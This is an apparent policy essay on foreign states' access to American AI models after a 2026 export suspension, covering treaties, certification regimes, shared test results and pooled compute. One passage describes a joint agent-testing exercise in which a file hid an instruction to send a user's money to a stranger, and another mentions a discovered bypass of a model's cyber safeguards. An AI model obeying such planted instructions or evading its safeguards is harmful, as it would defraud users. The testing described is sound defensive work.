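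The government issued no order this time. In early June, President Trump had signed an executive order on a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Fortune reported that OpenAI described its own arrangement as voluntary, but the company had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight and had good reason to agree. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and "global partners who need them".

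A two-week delay is a minor inconvenience to most foreign users, but it matters more to a bank or ministry whose attackers may already have comparable tools. A guarantee against cut-offs would not have prevented the delay, since nobody abroad lost anything they had been using. A state that wants the newest models when American companies get them would need a right to new releases as well as protection for existing services.

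### Whether using a model abroad is an export

Foreign governments could rely more easily on access to American models if they knew when US law allowed Washington to end it. The June order left this unsettled. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth the article calls unprecedented.

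The letter also cited a rule that seems too narrow to justify its restrictions. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rule concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The department did not explain why that rule should stop civilians in countries such as Norway from using Fable 5. It cited a second provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

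Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control. The first is the model's weights, or trained parameters. Export law fits these best, but Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. The second is the model's output. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled products, and instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. The third is any use of the running model from abroad, which the government might claim is itself an export. The June order needed this last claim, or at least an argument that only a total ban could stop the dangerous outputs.

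The claim is doubtful. US regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend them to remote access to controlled technology. The House would have had less reason to do so if the existing law were clear. The government's best reply is that users can extract a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States does not cover that version.

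Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Legion's lawyers, records that access returned a week later and Legion dropped the case. The government therefore lifted the restriction without a court ruling against it, and could impose it again.

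### Who can switch off a model

Access comes in several technical forms, and the people who can end it differ from one to the next.

| Form of access | Who can end it | What the user has left |
|---|---|---|
| Public application | The developer, by its own choice or on its government's orders | Earlier answers and saved work |
| Programming interface (API) | The developer and its government, and any cloud company or software vendor in between | Its own software, which now needs another model |
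| Vetted-user programme | The developer, one user at a time, and its government if it must approve members | Whatever the user found while it had access |
| Model hosted inside the recipient state | Whoever controls the weights and the machines | A working copy, if the recipient holds the weights |

An application is the simplest case, because the user knows which company supplies it. When software uses a model through an API, the dependence can be harder to see. For example, a health ministry might buy appointment software from a local firm that sends patients' messages to an American model through a cloud company. The ministry would have no contract with the model's developer and may not know which model it is using. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies after the order, recommends tracing every such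 connection, including those in automated tools, and singles out software that moves automatically to the latest model. A ministry with that setting could have started using Fable 5 on Tuesday without choosing to, then lost access on Friday.

A vetted-user programme gives stronger tools to fewer people. Anthropic chooses Glasswing members partly by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and it estimated that for most of its newer partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous model, but it favours companies whose software is used around the world. A small country's tax authority might not qualify even if it is indispensable at home. Membership is also easy to revoke, because the supplier knows who each user is.

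A developer can host a model inside the recipient state in two ways. It can run the model in a local data centre and keep the weights encrypted, which lets it cut off access by withholding the keys. Or it can hand over the weights, after which neither the developer nor its government can stop the copy from running. The state's hospitals would then not lose the model overnight, although the developer and its government could refuse to provide newer versions, and the state may still need foreign chips and engineers to keep the system working.

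Handing over weights is the kind of transfer that export law covers most clearly. A government may tolerate foreign users of an API because it can cut off their access later, but it has to be more cautious about weights, which it can't take back. A recipient is therefore most likely to get a hosted copy of an older or weaker model, which would still be good enough for many public services.

### The security case for cutting access

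The case for the June order starts with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If someone finds a reliable way around them, anyone with a subscription has a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Sacks said that the method Amazon found enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

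An official who is warned that a model may be dangerous has to compare two possible mistakes. If the official suspends a safe model, its users lose some days of work. If the official leaves a dangerous one running, an attacker could use it to prepare an intrusion into a power grid or a hospital network, and nobody can recall instructions the model has already given. If the second mistake would be a thousand times as harmful, suspension makes sense even when the chance of real danger is only slightly above one in a thousand. Waiting for proof or giving foreign users a month's warning would defeat the purpose, because attackers could keep using the model in the meantime.

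There are also reasons to restrict foreign users in particular. The administration feared use by military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern, which can open accounts through front companies in friendly states. American police can also question a suspicious user more easily at home than abroad. A staggered release gives defenders a head start. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials wanted American intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could use the models. Foreign hospitals and banks would share some of the benefit, because much of the software that American defenders repair also runs abroad.

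This is a strong argument for a power to suspend models quickly. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Whether this suspension was justified depends on how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration. If so, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also said that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

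The order's breadth is harder to defend. It kept out Anthropic's own foreign researchers, who might have helped repair the safeguards. It also covered allied agencies whose job was to defend networks. CEPA objected that both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the Defense Secretary celebrated the order as vindication in a separate quarrel with Anthropic. Foreign governments have to consider that an American political dispute could interrupt their services, even though none of this proves that the security concern was a pretext.

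Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not treat the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them or any other ally. The facts support him, since the order applied to every nationality and Americans lost the models too. His point helps predict what Washington will do next, but a hospital that loses access to a model needs a replacement whatever the motive was.

Americans' loss of access may also have helped foreigners. Rozenshtein observed that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell its domestic customers from its foreign ones. Companies now have a reason to build reliable nationality checks, which could allow the next order to cut off foreigners alone. American businesses would then have less reason to complain, and the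 suspension might last longer.

### Would a contract or a treaty have held?

The best-known proposal for preventing a repeat is *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues for the T7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7. It urges the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees for safe and durable access" to compute, data, models and platforms. It recommends binding access rights, which would entitle a state to a service, and continuity clauses. It also calls for shared infrastructure, more varied suppliers and smaller models that need less computing power. The paper is brief and does not draft the clauses, so the June case is useful for working out what they would have to contain.

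A contract with Anthropic would not have kept the models on. Legion had a contract, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its complaint as asserting a "contractual right and license to access and use Fable 5". Anthropic still switched the model off, because a company cannot promise to break its own country's law. Contracts commonly excuse a supplier whose government forbids it to deliver, and where they do not, the customer gets money rather than the service. Fable 5 was off for more than 400 hours. Cloud companies often promise that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about nine hours of failure a year, but the usual remedy for missing that target is a credit on the next bill.

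A contract can still limit the disruption from a suspension. A health ministry could require its supplier to keep the previous model available, warn it as soon as the law allows, and store its data in a format other systems can read. It could also require yearly tests of a replacement. A company could meet these duties while obeying an order to suspend one model, even in a week like that of 12 June.

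A treaty would go further, because it would bind the American government itself. But governments rarely sign away the power to act in an emergency. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. If an AI treaty had contained a similar exception, the American government would have invoked it in June. Without one, the order would have breached the treaty, and the injured state could have demanded compensation or retaliated, but it could not have turned the model back on. American courts enforce a treaty against the government only if it has force in domestic law, and Congress can override it with a later statute.

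So neither instrument would have stopped the order, and a clause that tried to forbid such orders entirely would probably never get an American signature. A narrower clause has better prospects. The events of June suggest what it might say:

- **Who stays connected.** Lutnick's annex showed that the government can exempt named organisations and their foreign staff. A treaty could list hospitals, cyber defence agencies and other essential users in advance, so that they would not have to wait for a letter.
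- **What the supplier may block.** Anthropic's eventual repair was a filter that stops the behaviour Amazon had found and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. A government with a concern about cyberattacks could block those requests at once and leave translation or medical notes alone.
- **What replaces the model.** If a filter takes two weeks to build, as this one roughly did, users need the previous model in the meantime.
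- **Who sees the evidence.** The United States could show the reasons for a suspension to a partner's technical agency within days, under the same secrecy that allies already apply to intelligence.

Such a clause would allow the immediate action that the security argument requires, while making a long or sweeping suspension harder to justify. But the United States would still judge whether there was an emergency, and a state with no way to retaliate would have to rely on the United States wanting to be trusted the next time. The list of essential users would also cause disputes, since the United States would have to approve it and could leave out a ministry it distrusted.

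The clause also would not cover ENISA's lack of Mythos 5.1 or the delay to GPT-5.6, because both were failures to supply new models. Only a binding access right could address them, such as a rule that a partner's cyber defence agency receives each new model within 30 days of the first American user getting it. That is a far larger commitment, because the supplier would have to promise models that do not exist yet and whose dangers nobody has measured.

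The June order is also a weaker test than it may seem. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and those that had could return to Opus 4.8. Kohli (2026) nevertheless wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, a column for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, that a model on which businesses worldwide had built their workflows had simply disappeared. The order gave governments good reason to raise their estimate of *p*, the chance of a cut-off in the earlier calculation, but little evidence about *L*, the resulting loss. That loss would be far greater if Washington suspended every model from one company after five years of use.

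### Altman's forum and the Evian summit

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France five days after the order. On 17 June they discussed AI over lunch with the heads of several American companies. Emmanuel Macron, Keir Starmer and Friedrich Merz attended, as did Donald Trump and Howard Lutnick, whose department had just cut off the other countries' access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international forum to set standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that the United States might lead it. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that countries and companies had been coming together around the idea, and that he hoped standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

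Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. The forum would set accepted standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). O'Keefe had proposed much the same conditional access two years earlier, but this proposal came from a company that sells models. A participating state would commit to the standards and could otherwise decide, in Altman's words, "how best to use" the technology.

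The forum would depend on OpenAI and its competitors to supply the models, and the US government could still forbid them to do so. When Altman's article appeared, OpenAI was withholding GPT-5.6 from most of the world at the US government's request. A state could therefore follow every rule and still lose access, unless the United States agreed to limit its use of export controls. Altman's outline, as SiliconANGLE reported it, did not include such a limit or specify who would decide whether a state had complied.

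The arrangements the forum has been compared to do not supply this missing part. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened it to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That body coordinates financial rules among large economies, but its decisions are not legally binding and it has no product to hand out or withhold. Altman mentioned aviation safety and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium plant much more easily than they can see how a company trains a model inside its data centre. Analysts writing for Brookings wanted the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. For a recipient, the agreement would have to be enforceable against the supplier's government as well as the companies.

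Few Global Majority countries took part in this discussion. Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, sat beside Altman at the lunch, and South Korea's president also attended, so the gathering was somewhat wider than the G7. But Lehane described the forum as a place for "the different democratic countries" to work together, which could exclude much of Africa and Asia, and arguably Egypt itself. That description fits poorly with Altman's statement two weeks later that everyone on Earth should benefit.

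Some of the loudest calls for alternatives came from people who stood to profit from them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call". Cohere would gain if governments bought fewer American models, though that does not make him wrong. Before 12 June, a company in Nairobi could pay to use the newest public model, provided that Anthropic served its country. Under the forum, its government might have to accept rules written elsewhere to secure the same access. Nobody has shown that Washington restricted access in order to create demand for a guarantee, but states that have just lost access are easier to persuade to accept one.

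## National safety rules that other states recognise

Under Altman's forum, states would follow an international body's standards to keep their access to models. Instead, each state could write its own AI law and accept other states' laws that met a common minimum. Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for licensing flight crews but issues no licences itself. China's civil aviation law recognises a foreign crew licence if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's, so a pilot does not have to qualify again in China even if the issuing country's law differs from China's.

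### Certifying the regulator

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a similar system for frontier models. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions, meaning national regulatory systems, and leave the companies to national regulators. It would work in five steps:

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards together with regulators and companies. In one version, each state would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The suggested cut-offs are 10^24 computing operations to train a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre.
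2. Each state puts these standards into its own law and decides how to apply them.
3. The IAIO checks that the law exists and that the state can enforce it.
4. Members refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They may also stop exporting chips and models to those jurisdictions.
5. The IAIO can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that keeps trading with uncertified states loses its own certificate.

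The fifth step is optional but important. Enforcing an international agreement usually takes political effort that each state would rather leave to the others. With this step, members would enforce the rules by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so. But if one large market left, others might follow. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a related arrangement in which only states with a certified regime could import advanced chips.

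Keeping inspections national benefits frontier states, because foreign inspectors could learn how a company trains its models. But other members then have to trust the American or Chinese regulator. Trager and colleagues admit that some standards can't be written without secret technical knowledge. A frontier state might then recommend a rule without explaining why it is necessary, and other members would have to decide whether to believe it.

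### What stays national

| Power | What the state keeps | What it gives up in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Writing AI law | The form of the law, stricter rules, and all rules on ordinary AI | The option of leaving frontier AI unlicensed |
| Overseeing companies | Inspections, licences and penalties | The option of passing a law and ignoring it |
| Choosing AI systems | Free choice among systems from certified states | Systems from uncertified states, at least in products for export |
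| Trading in chips and models | The right to impose tighter controls | The right to supply an uncertified neighbour, if enforcement is a condition |
| Military and intelligence AI | Full control | Nothing |

National AI laws often exempt the military. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample. These exemptions make certification easier for states to accept, but a government could also escape the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

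For a state without frontier developers, the most serious loss could be its choice of AI systems. That loss depends on a detail that Trager and colleagues leave open. In one passage, importing states check only where the AI behind a product was trained, while in another, every jurisdiction in the supply chain must be certified. Suppose the United States is certified and a company in an uncertified country builds a farming app on an American model. The company could export the app under the first rule but not under the second. If China stayed out of the scheme, either rule would force companies that build on Chinese open-weight models to change models or lose their export markets, even if their own country was certified. That country would have a weaker outside option, although it could still download the Chinese models.

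The United States might not qualify either. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so it is not a licensing system. If the IAIO required licences and the United States had only this framework, members would have to either ban products built with American AI or exempt the country that most needs regulating, and few would choose the ban. The scheme therefore depends on legislation in the frontier states, and good regulation in other countries can't make up for its absence.

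### Recognising test results

States could start with a smaller step, mutual recognition of test results, in which one country's institute tests a model and another country accepts the results without repeating the tests. The second country still decides how to act on the results, so it might allow the model in schools but forbid it in courts. Mutual recognition needs no new organisation or trade bans. It preserves more domestic control than certification but puts less pressure on states to regulate, because a country that ignores the results loses no trade.

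The obvious group to attempt this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ten members founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists them: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only Global Majority member, since Singapore and South Korea are rich industrial states. India, Brazil and China do not belong. The network took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Afterwards, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

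The members are still working out what a good test is. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported in February 2026 that the members agreed on eight principles, including that evaluators should state their objectives, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. In July they completed their first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. It is advice to evaluators and does not oblige any government to accept another's findings.

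Secrecy is an obstacle that better guidance can't entirely remove. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons or methods for bypassing safeguards. That is sensible, but a foreign regulator may then have to accept the most important results without seeing the evidence. National interests are also a factor. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

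### What joint testing has produced

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The second compared safeguards across languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes separate analyses of Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and other languages. Every member except the United States took part in the third, which concerned agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

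For the fraud and leak tests, the participants gave two models tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked their judgements. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it, but failed a harmless one if it refused, so the scores measure usefulness as well as safety.

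According to AISI, the agents passed only about 40 per cent of tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for the larger model and 35 per cent for the smaller. Even on the most favourable combinations of model and risk, they reached only 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise that used conversations. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe. The agents did slightly better in English than in other languages overall, but worse than in some of them on particular measures. A regulator in Nairobi therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way in Kiswahili as it did when tested in English.

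These results could not have supported mutual recognition. Seah and colleagues identify the tested models only as A and B, so no regulator could use the scores to approve a particular product. They also say the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods. It produced shared tasks, translations and scoring rules, which institutes would need before they could rely on each other's results.

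Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks and their tools, and translated and annotated the Kiswahili material. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's part in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating results to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. They note that this does not show whether Kenya could have done so.

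Adan and colleagues distinguish between content authority (supplying tasks or languages) and framework authority (deciding what counts as harm and how to score it). Kenya gained content authority. But the division between rich and poor doesn't explain every role. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues classify it as running tests that others had designed, although the EU has the money and staff to change that if it wants to.

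### A convention with separate protocols

A treaty could turn this technical cooperation into obligations. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) recommends a framework convention, the form states used for climate change. Countries first agree on goals, principles and procedures, then negotiate specific commitments in protocols, which each country signs separately. Three of the paper's nine possible protocols concern benefits: access to safe AI, AI for global public goods, and a fair distribution of the gains. Four deal with risks and two with how humanity should make decisions about AI.

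The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk to the world:

- Systems with negligible risk would face no common restrictions, and each state could regulate them or not.
- Those with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- If the risk was higher but still tolerable, only an international joint laboratory could develop and run the system.
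- Nobody could develop a system with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

The second tier closely resembles the IAIO scheme. The third and fourth would take much more power from frontier states, because an international council would set the limits above which a company could not train a model at home. A state with no such company would give up little power that it could use soon, but it would have to admit monitors to relevant AI facilities on its territory.

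Under the structure Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe, a state could join the safety protocol without joining the ones on benefits, or the reverse. Separate signatures help preserve domestic control because a government can refuse one commitment without losing the rest. But they also undo the exchange of safety for benefits that might persuade states to join. A rich country could sign the safety protocol without paying for others' access, while a poorer one could accept the access and leave its data centres unregulated. The drafters could prevent this by making each protocol take effect only for states that had joined all the protocols, but reluctant governments would then be more likely to stay out entirely.

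Cass-Beggs and colleagues want to negotiate the safety protocol early because a catastrophe might be possible within a few years, and they want it eventually to apply to every country. They set no such goal for the benefit protocols, though they say governments could work on both at once. They also argue that states are more likely to agree to redistribute AI's gains, and to keep that promise, if they commit before the gains arrive. Poorer countries therefore have a good reason to insist on negotiating benefits at the same time as safety.

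Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a hybrid, a broad convention that contains specific duties from the start on issues where states agree. This would avoid an empty first treaty, but the duties might cover only what governments were doing anyway. The Council of Europe's AI convention shows the risk of optional commitments. Negotiators finished it in roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026), and countries outside Europe can join. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that each country can decide how it applies to the private sector, which develops most frontier AI.

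### A small state applies

A hypothetical country of three million people has no testing institute and no frontier developer. A foreign company runs a data centre there with 1,500 AI chips, and a few local firms adapt open-weight models for banks and clinics. The country wants an IAIO certificate so that the local firms can sell abroad.

The country first needs a law. Because the data centre has more than the suggested limit of 1,000 chips, its operator must have a licence, account for its chips, protect itself against hackers and report any customer who trains a frontier model. The local firms need no licence if they stay below the training limit. The country must still be able to license a frontier developer, in case one arrives, and may have to amend its customs law to restrict trade with uncertified states. It also needs a regulator that can fine the data centre's owner, and courts that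 will uphold the fine even if the owner is one of the country's largest investors.

The country doesn't need its own team of model testers. Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor companies for any state that asked, which would save the country the cost of building and maintaining a technical agency. The agency that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would similarly license and audit companies in countries without an accredited body. That agency could also accredit "national or other" safety organisations, which could include a regional institute. Ten neighbouring countries could share one, with staff who know the region's languages. The institute could inspect the data centre and test models, but the country itself would still have to punish violations, since the IAIO would not certify a state whose regulator received reports and did nothing.

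A state that fails an audit can fix the problem with help from other states. When ICAO found a serious weakness in Kyrgyzstan's aviation oversight in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the problem. AI regulators would need similar help, probably more often, because the standards would change faster.

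In return, local firms could sell AI products in member markets, and the country would meet one condition for importing advanced chips. Foreign developers might also be more willing to offer their models there, since Ho and colleagues observe that unsuitable or inconsistent national rules can deter them. However, Trager and colleagues describe certification as necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. The United States could still refuse a chip licence or suspend a model, as it did in June, even if the country met every IAIO requirement.

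### Whether recognition keeps newcomers out

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created to fight money laundering, has spread its rules widely. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures are better evidence that pressure gets countries to comply than that the rules reduce money laundering. An AI standard could spread the same way from a few frontier states to countries that had no part in writing it, and those countries' companies would then need certificates to sell abroad.

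ICAO began with a broader group of states, as 52 governments negotiated its founding convention in 1944. Trager and colleagues want non-frontier states on the IAIO's board too, but suggest that the states most advanced in AI might have reserved seats, as nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Frontier states may not join without such influence. Their companies would also gain if the standards were easy for large firms to meet and expensive for small ones. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which is relevant to who might find the idea attractive but doesn't discredit it.

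The effect of licensing depends heavily on how much training computation triggers it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by Belfield's figures. A limit of 10^24 would therefore cover models trained with a twentieth as much computation, perhaps including a publicly funded model for a region's languages. The 10^26 limit that Belfield describes as an emerging standard would have exempted GPT-4. A high limit spares newcomers the cost of licensing, but it may exempt dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

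A country that meets the standard can still face a barrier. The US aviation authority assesses foreign regulators itself and can ban a country's airlines, and Trager and colleagues allow for similar programmes in AI. They mention a safeguard from electrical goods, where an international certification system forbids members to repeat each other's tests. An AI agreement could adopt that rule and require importing states to accept a certified regulator's work. Trade law also offers some protection because it prohibits safety measures that are disguised restrictions on trade, but governments could again invoke the exception for essential security.

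Supporters of shared testing usually argue that it lowers everyone's costs. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* makes this case for the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found to write common assessment criteria. The foundation's work should produce evidence that different countries can reuse. OpenAI would benefit because many governments want to test its models, and as a founder it has a chance to influence the criteria its competitors will face.

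Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 states each want to test 20 models a year, at $1 million a test. Working separately, they would spend $600 million. If only one institute tests each model and the other 29 states each spend $20,000 checking its report, the total falls to about $32 million. But if 25 of the states could never have afforded any tests, each of them would go from spending nothing to spending up to $400,000 a year on checking reports. They would get evidence they previously lacked, which may well be worth the money, but the savings would go to developers and to states that already had institutes.

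The checking would also cost more if the original test didn't suit local conditions. A state might accept a British result on cyberattacks and still need its own tests of how a model handles fraud in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design were still at most partly independent if someone else controlled the computing power, funding or access to models. Free credits from an AI company help, but the company can withdraw them. To check a foreign certificate independently, Kenya would need computing power and model access that continue after a single evaluation, and the right to publish results the developer disliked.

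## Pooled computing power

An institute that wants to check a foreign model's test results needs chips to run the model, as does a hospital that hopes to keep an open-weight model working after its usual supplier cuts it off. Few poorer countries would use enough chips heavily enough to justify buying them. They can rent from a cloud company, which costs little at the start and leaves maintenance to the company. But the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report, warns that renting can become expensive over long periods and tie customers to one provider. It suggests regional data centres as one way to widen access. Low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's co-location capacity, which is data-centre space rented out for other organisations' machines.

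Pooling lets several states share computers that none of them could afford or fully use alone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends pooling to small and middle powers as one layer of a wider strategy. The other layers include access guarantees, open models and sovereignty over inference (running trained models on computers the state controls).

### Who owns the machines and whose law applies

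In a jointly owned regional centre, member governments pay agreed shares of the cost, put the chips on one member's territory and divide the computing time. The host gains a good deal of power over the other members, because its police can enter the building and its grid operator can cut the electricity. A treaty can restrain the host by giving the centre legal immunity, as CERN has in Switzerland and France. The other members would still struggle to get their data back if the host broke the treaty.

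Credits are a simpler arrangement, in which a government or company lets people in another country use a fixed number of hours on machines it owns and maintains. The recipient pays little or nothing and doesn't need its own maintenance engineers. But the donor decides whether to renew the credits and can forbid uses it dislikes.

A data embassy is a set of machines in a foreign country that stays under the law of the state that sent the data. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to set one up there for backup copies of Estonian government databases, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments run data centres there under their own law. A data embassy could suit a state that has sensitive records but too little electricity for an AI data centre. Estonia's example is a poor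 guide to the cost, though, because storing backups takes far fewer machines than running a busy AI service.

AI also makes the legal question harder. Governments now have to regulate where data is processed as well as where it is stored (World Economic Forum, 2026). A hospital can store encrypted patient files abroad and keep the key, but a model normally has to process the files unencrypted. Confidential computing reduces the risk of exposure by using chips that keep data encrypted in memory, so that the operator of the machines can't read it. The operator's nationality also matters because, under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls even if the company stores it abroad.

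| Arrangement | Who pays | Whose law covers the data | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned centre | Members, in agreed shares | The host's, unless a treaty gives the centre immunity | The host, or the members by vote |
| Credits on another state's machines | The donor | Mainly the donor's | The donor |
| Data embassy | The sending state | The sending state's, by agreement with the host | The host, by breaking the agreement |

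The government that licenses the chips could also weaken any of these arrangements over time by refusing to allow replacements.

### Dividing the hours

Suppose five states buy a centre with 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip). Running constantly, the chips would provide 8.76 million GPU-hours a year. The largest state pays 60 per cent of the cost and the others pay 10 per cent each. If hours are allocated in proportion to payment, each smaller state gets 876,000. If all five get equal shares, each receives about 1.75 million, but the largest state pays 60 per cent of the cost for 20 per cent of the hours and would probably soon leave. The states could instead allocate hours by need, which sounds fairer, but someone would have to decide whether a weather model in one country matters more than a language model in another.

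Users also have reasons to overstate their needs. In *FAIR Compute*, a presentation on British research computing, Zachariadis (2026) describes how people request more running time than their jobs need, which creates artificial scarcity while some machines sit idle. He adds that the usual fair-share rules suit a single institution's budget but may not work when institutions have to charge one another. States would have the same problem, with more at stake. A pool could charge members for the hours they reserve, whether or not they use them, and let them sell what they don't need. This would discourage inflated requests, but it would also favour richer members, which can more easily pay for hours they don't use.

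The treaty needs a separate rule for emergencies. A member that joined partly to protect itself from a cut-off like that of June 2026 would need machines on the day it lost access to its foreign model, when other members might need them too. The treaty could let hospitals and other essential services interrupt research jobs. That costs less than keeping chips idle, but researchers would have to save their work often and accept delays.

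Members must also agree on who will pay for the next set of chips. A government can open a data centre with one large grant but fail to budget for repairs, engineers or new hardware. Public money may also benefit private firms that use the machines or sell the research, a danger that the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "value capture". Members could charge commercial users the full price and put the money towards replacements.

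### India's public pool and Maitri

India has built the largest public pool of these examples, although it is national. Private cloud companies supply the machines, and the government subsidises their use by Indian researchers, firms and public bodies. *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100,000*, a trade-press report, quotes the programme's head as saying it offers around 38,000 GPUs for 60 to 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. He expected the next phase to need more than 100,000.

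Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* reported in February 2026 that 15,114 of the Indian programme's GPUs, about 40 per cent, were in use, and that the programme's portal had just over 300 users after almost a year. That averages about 50 GPUs per user, so a few large projects may account for much of the use.

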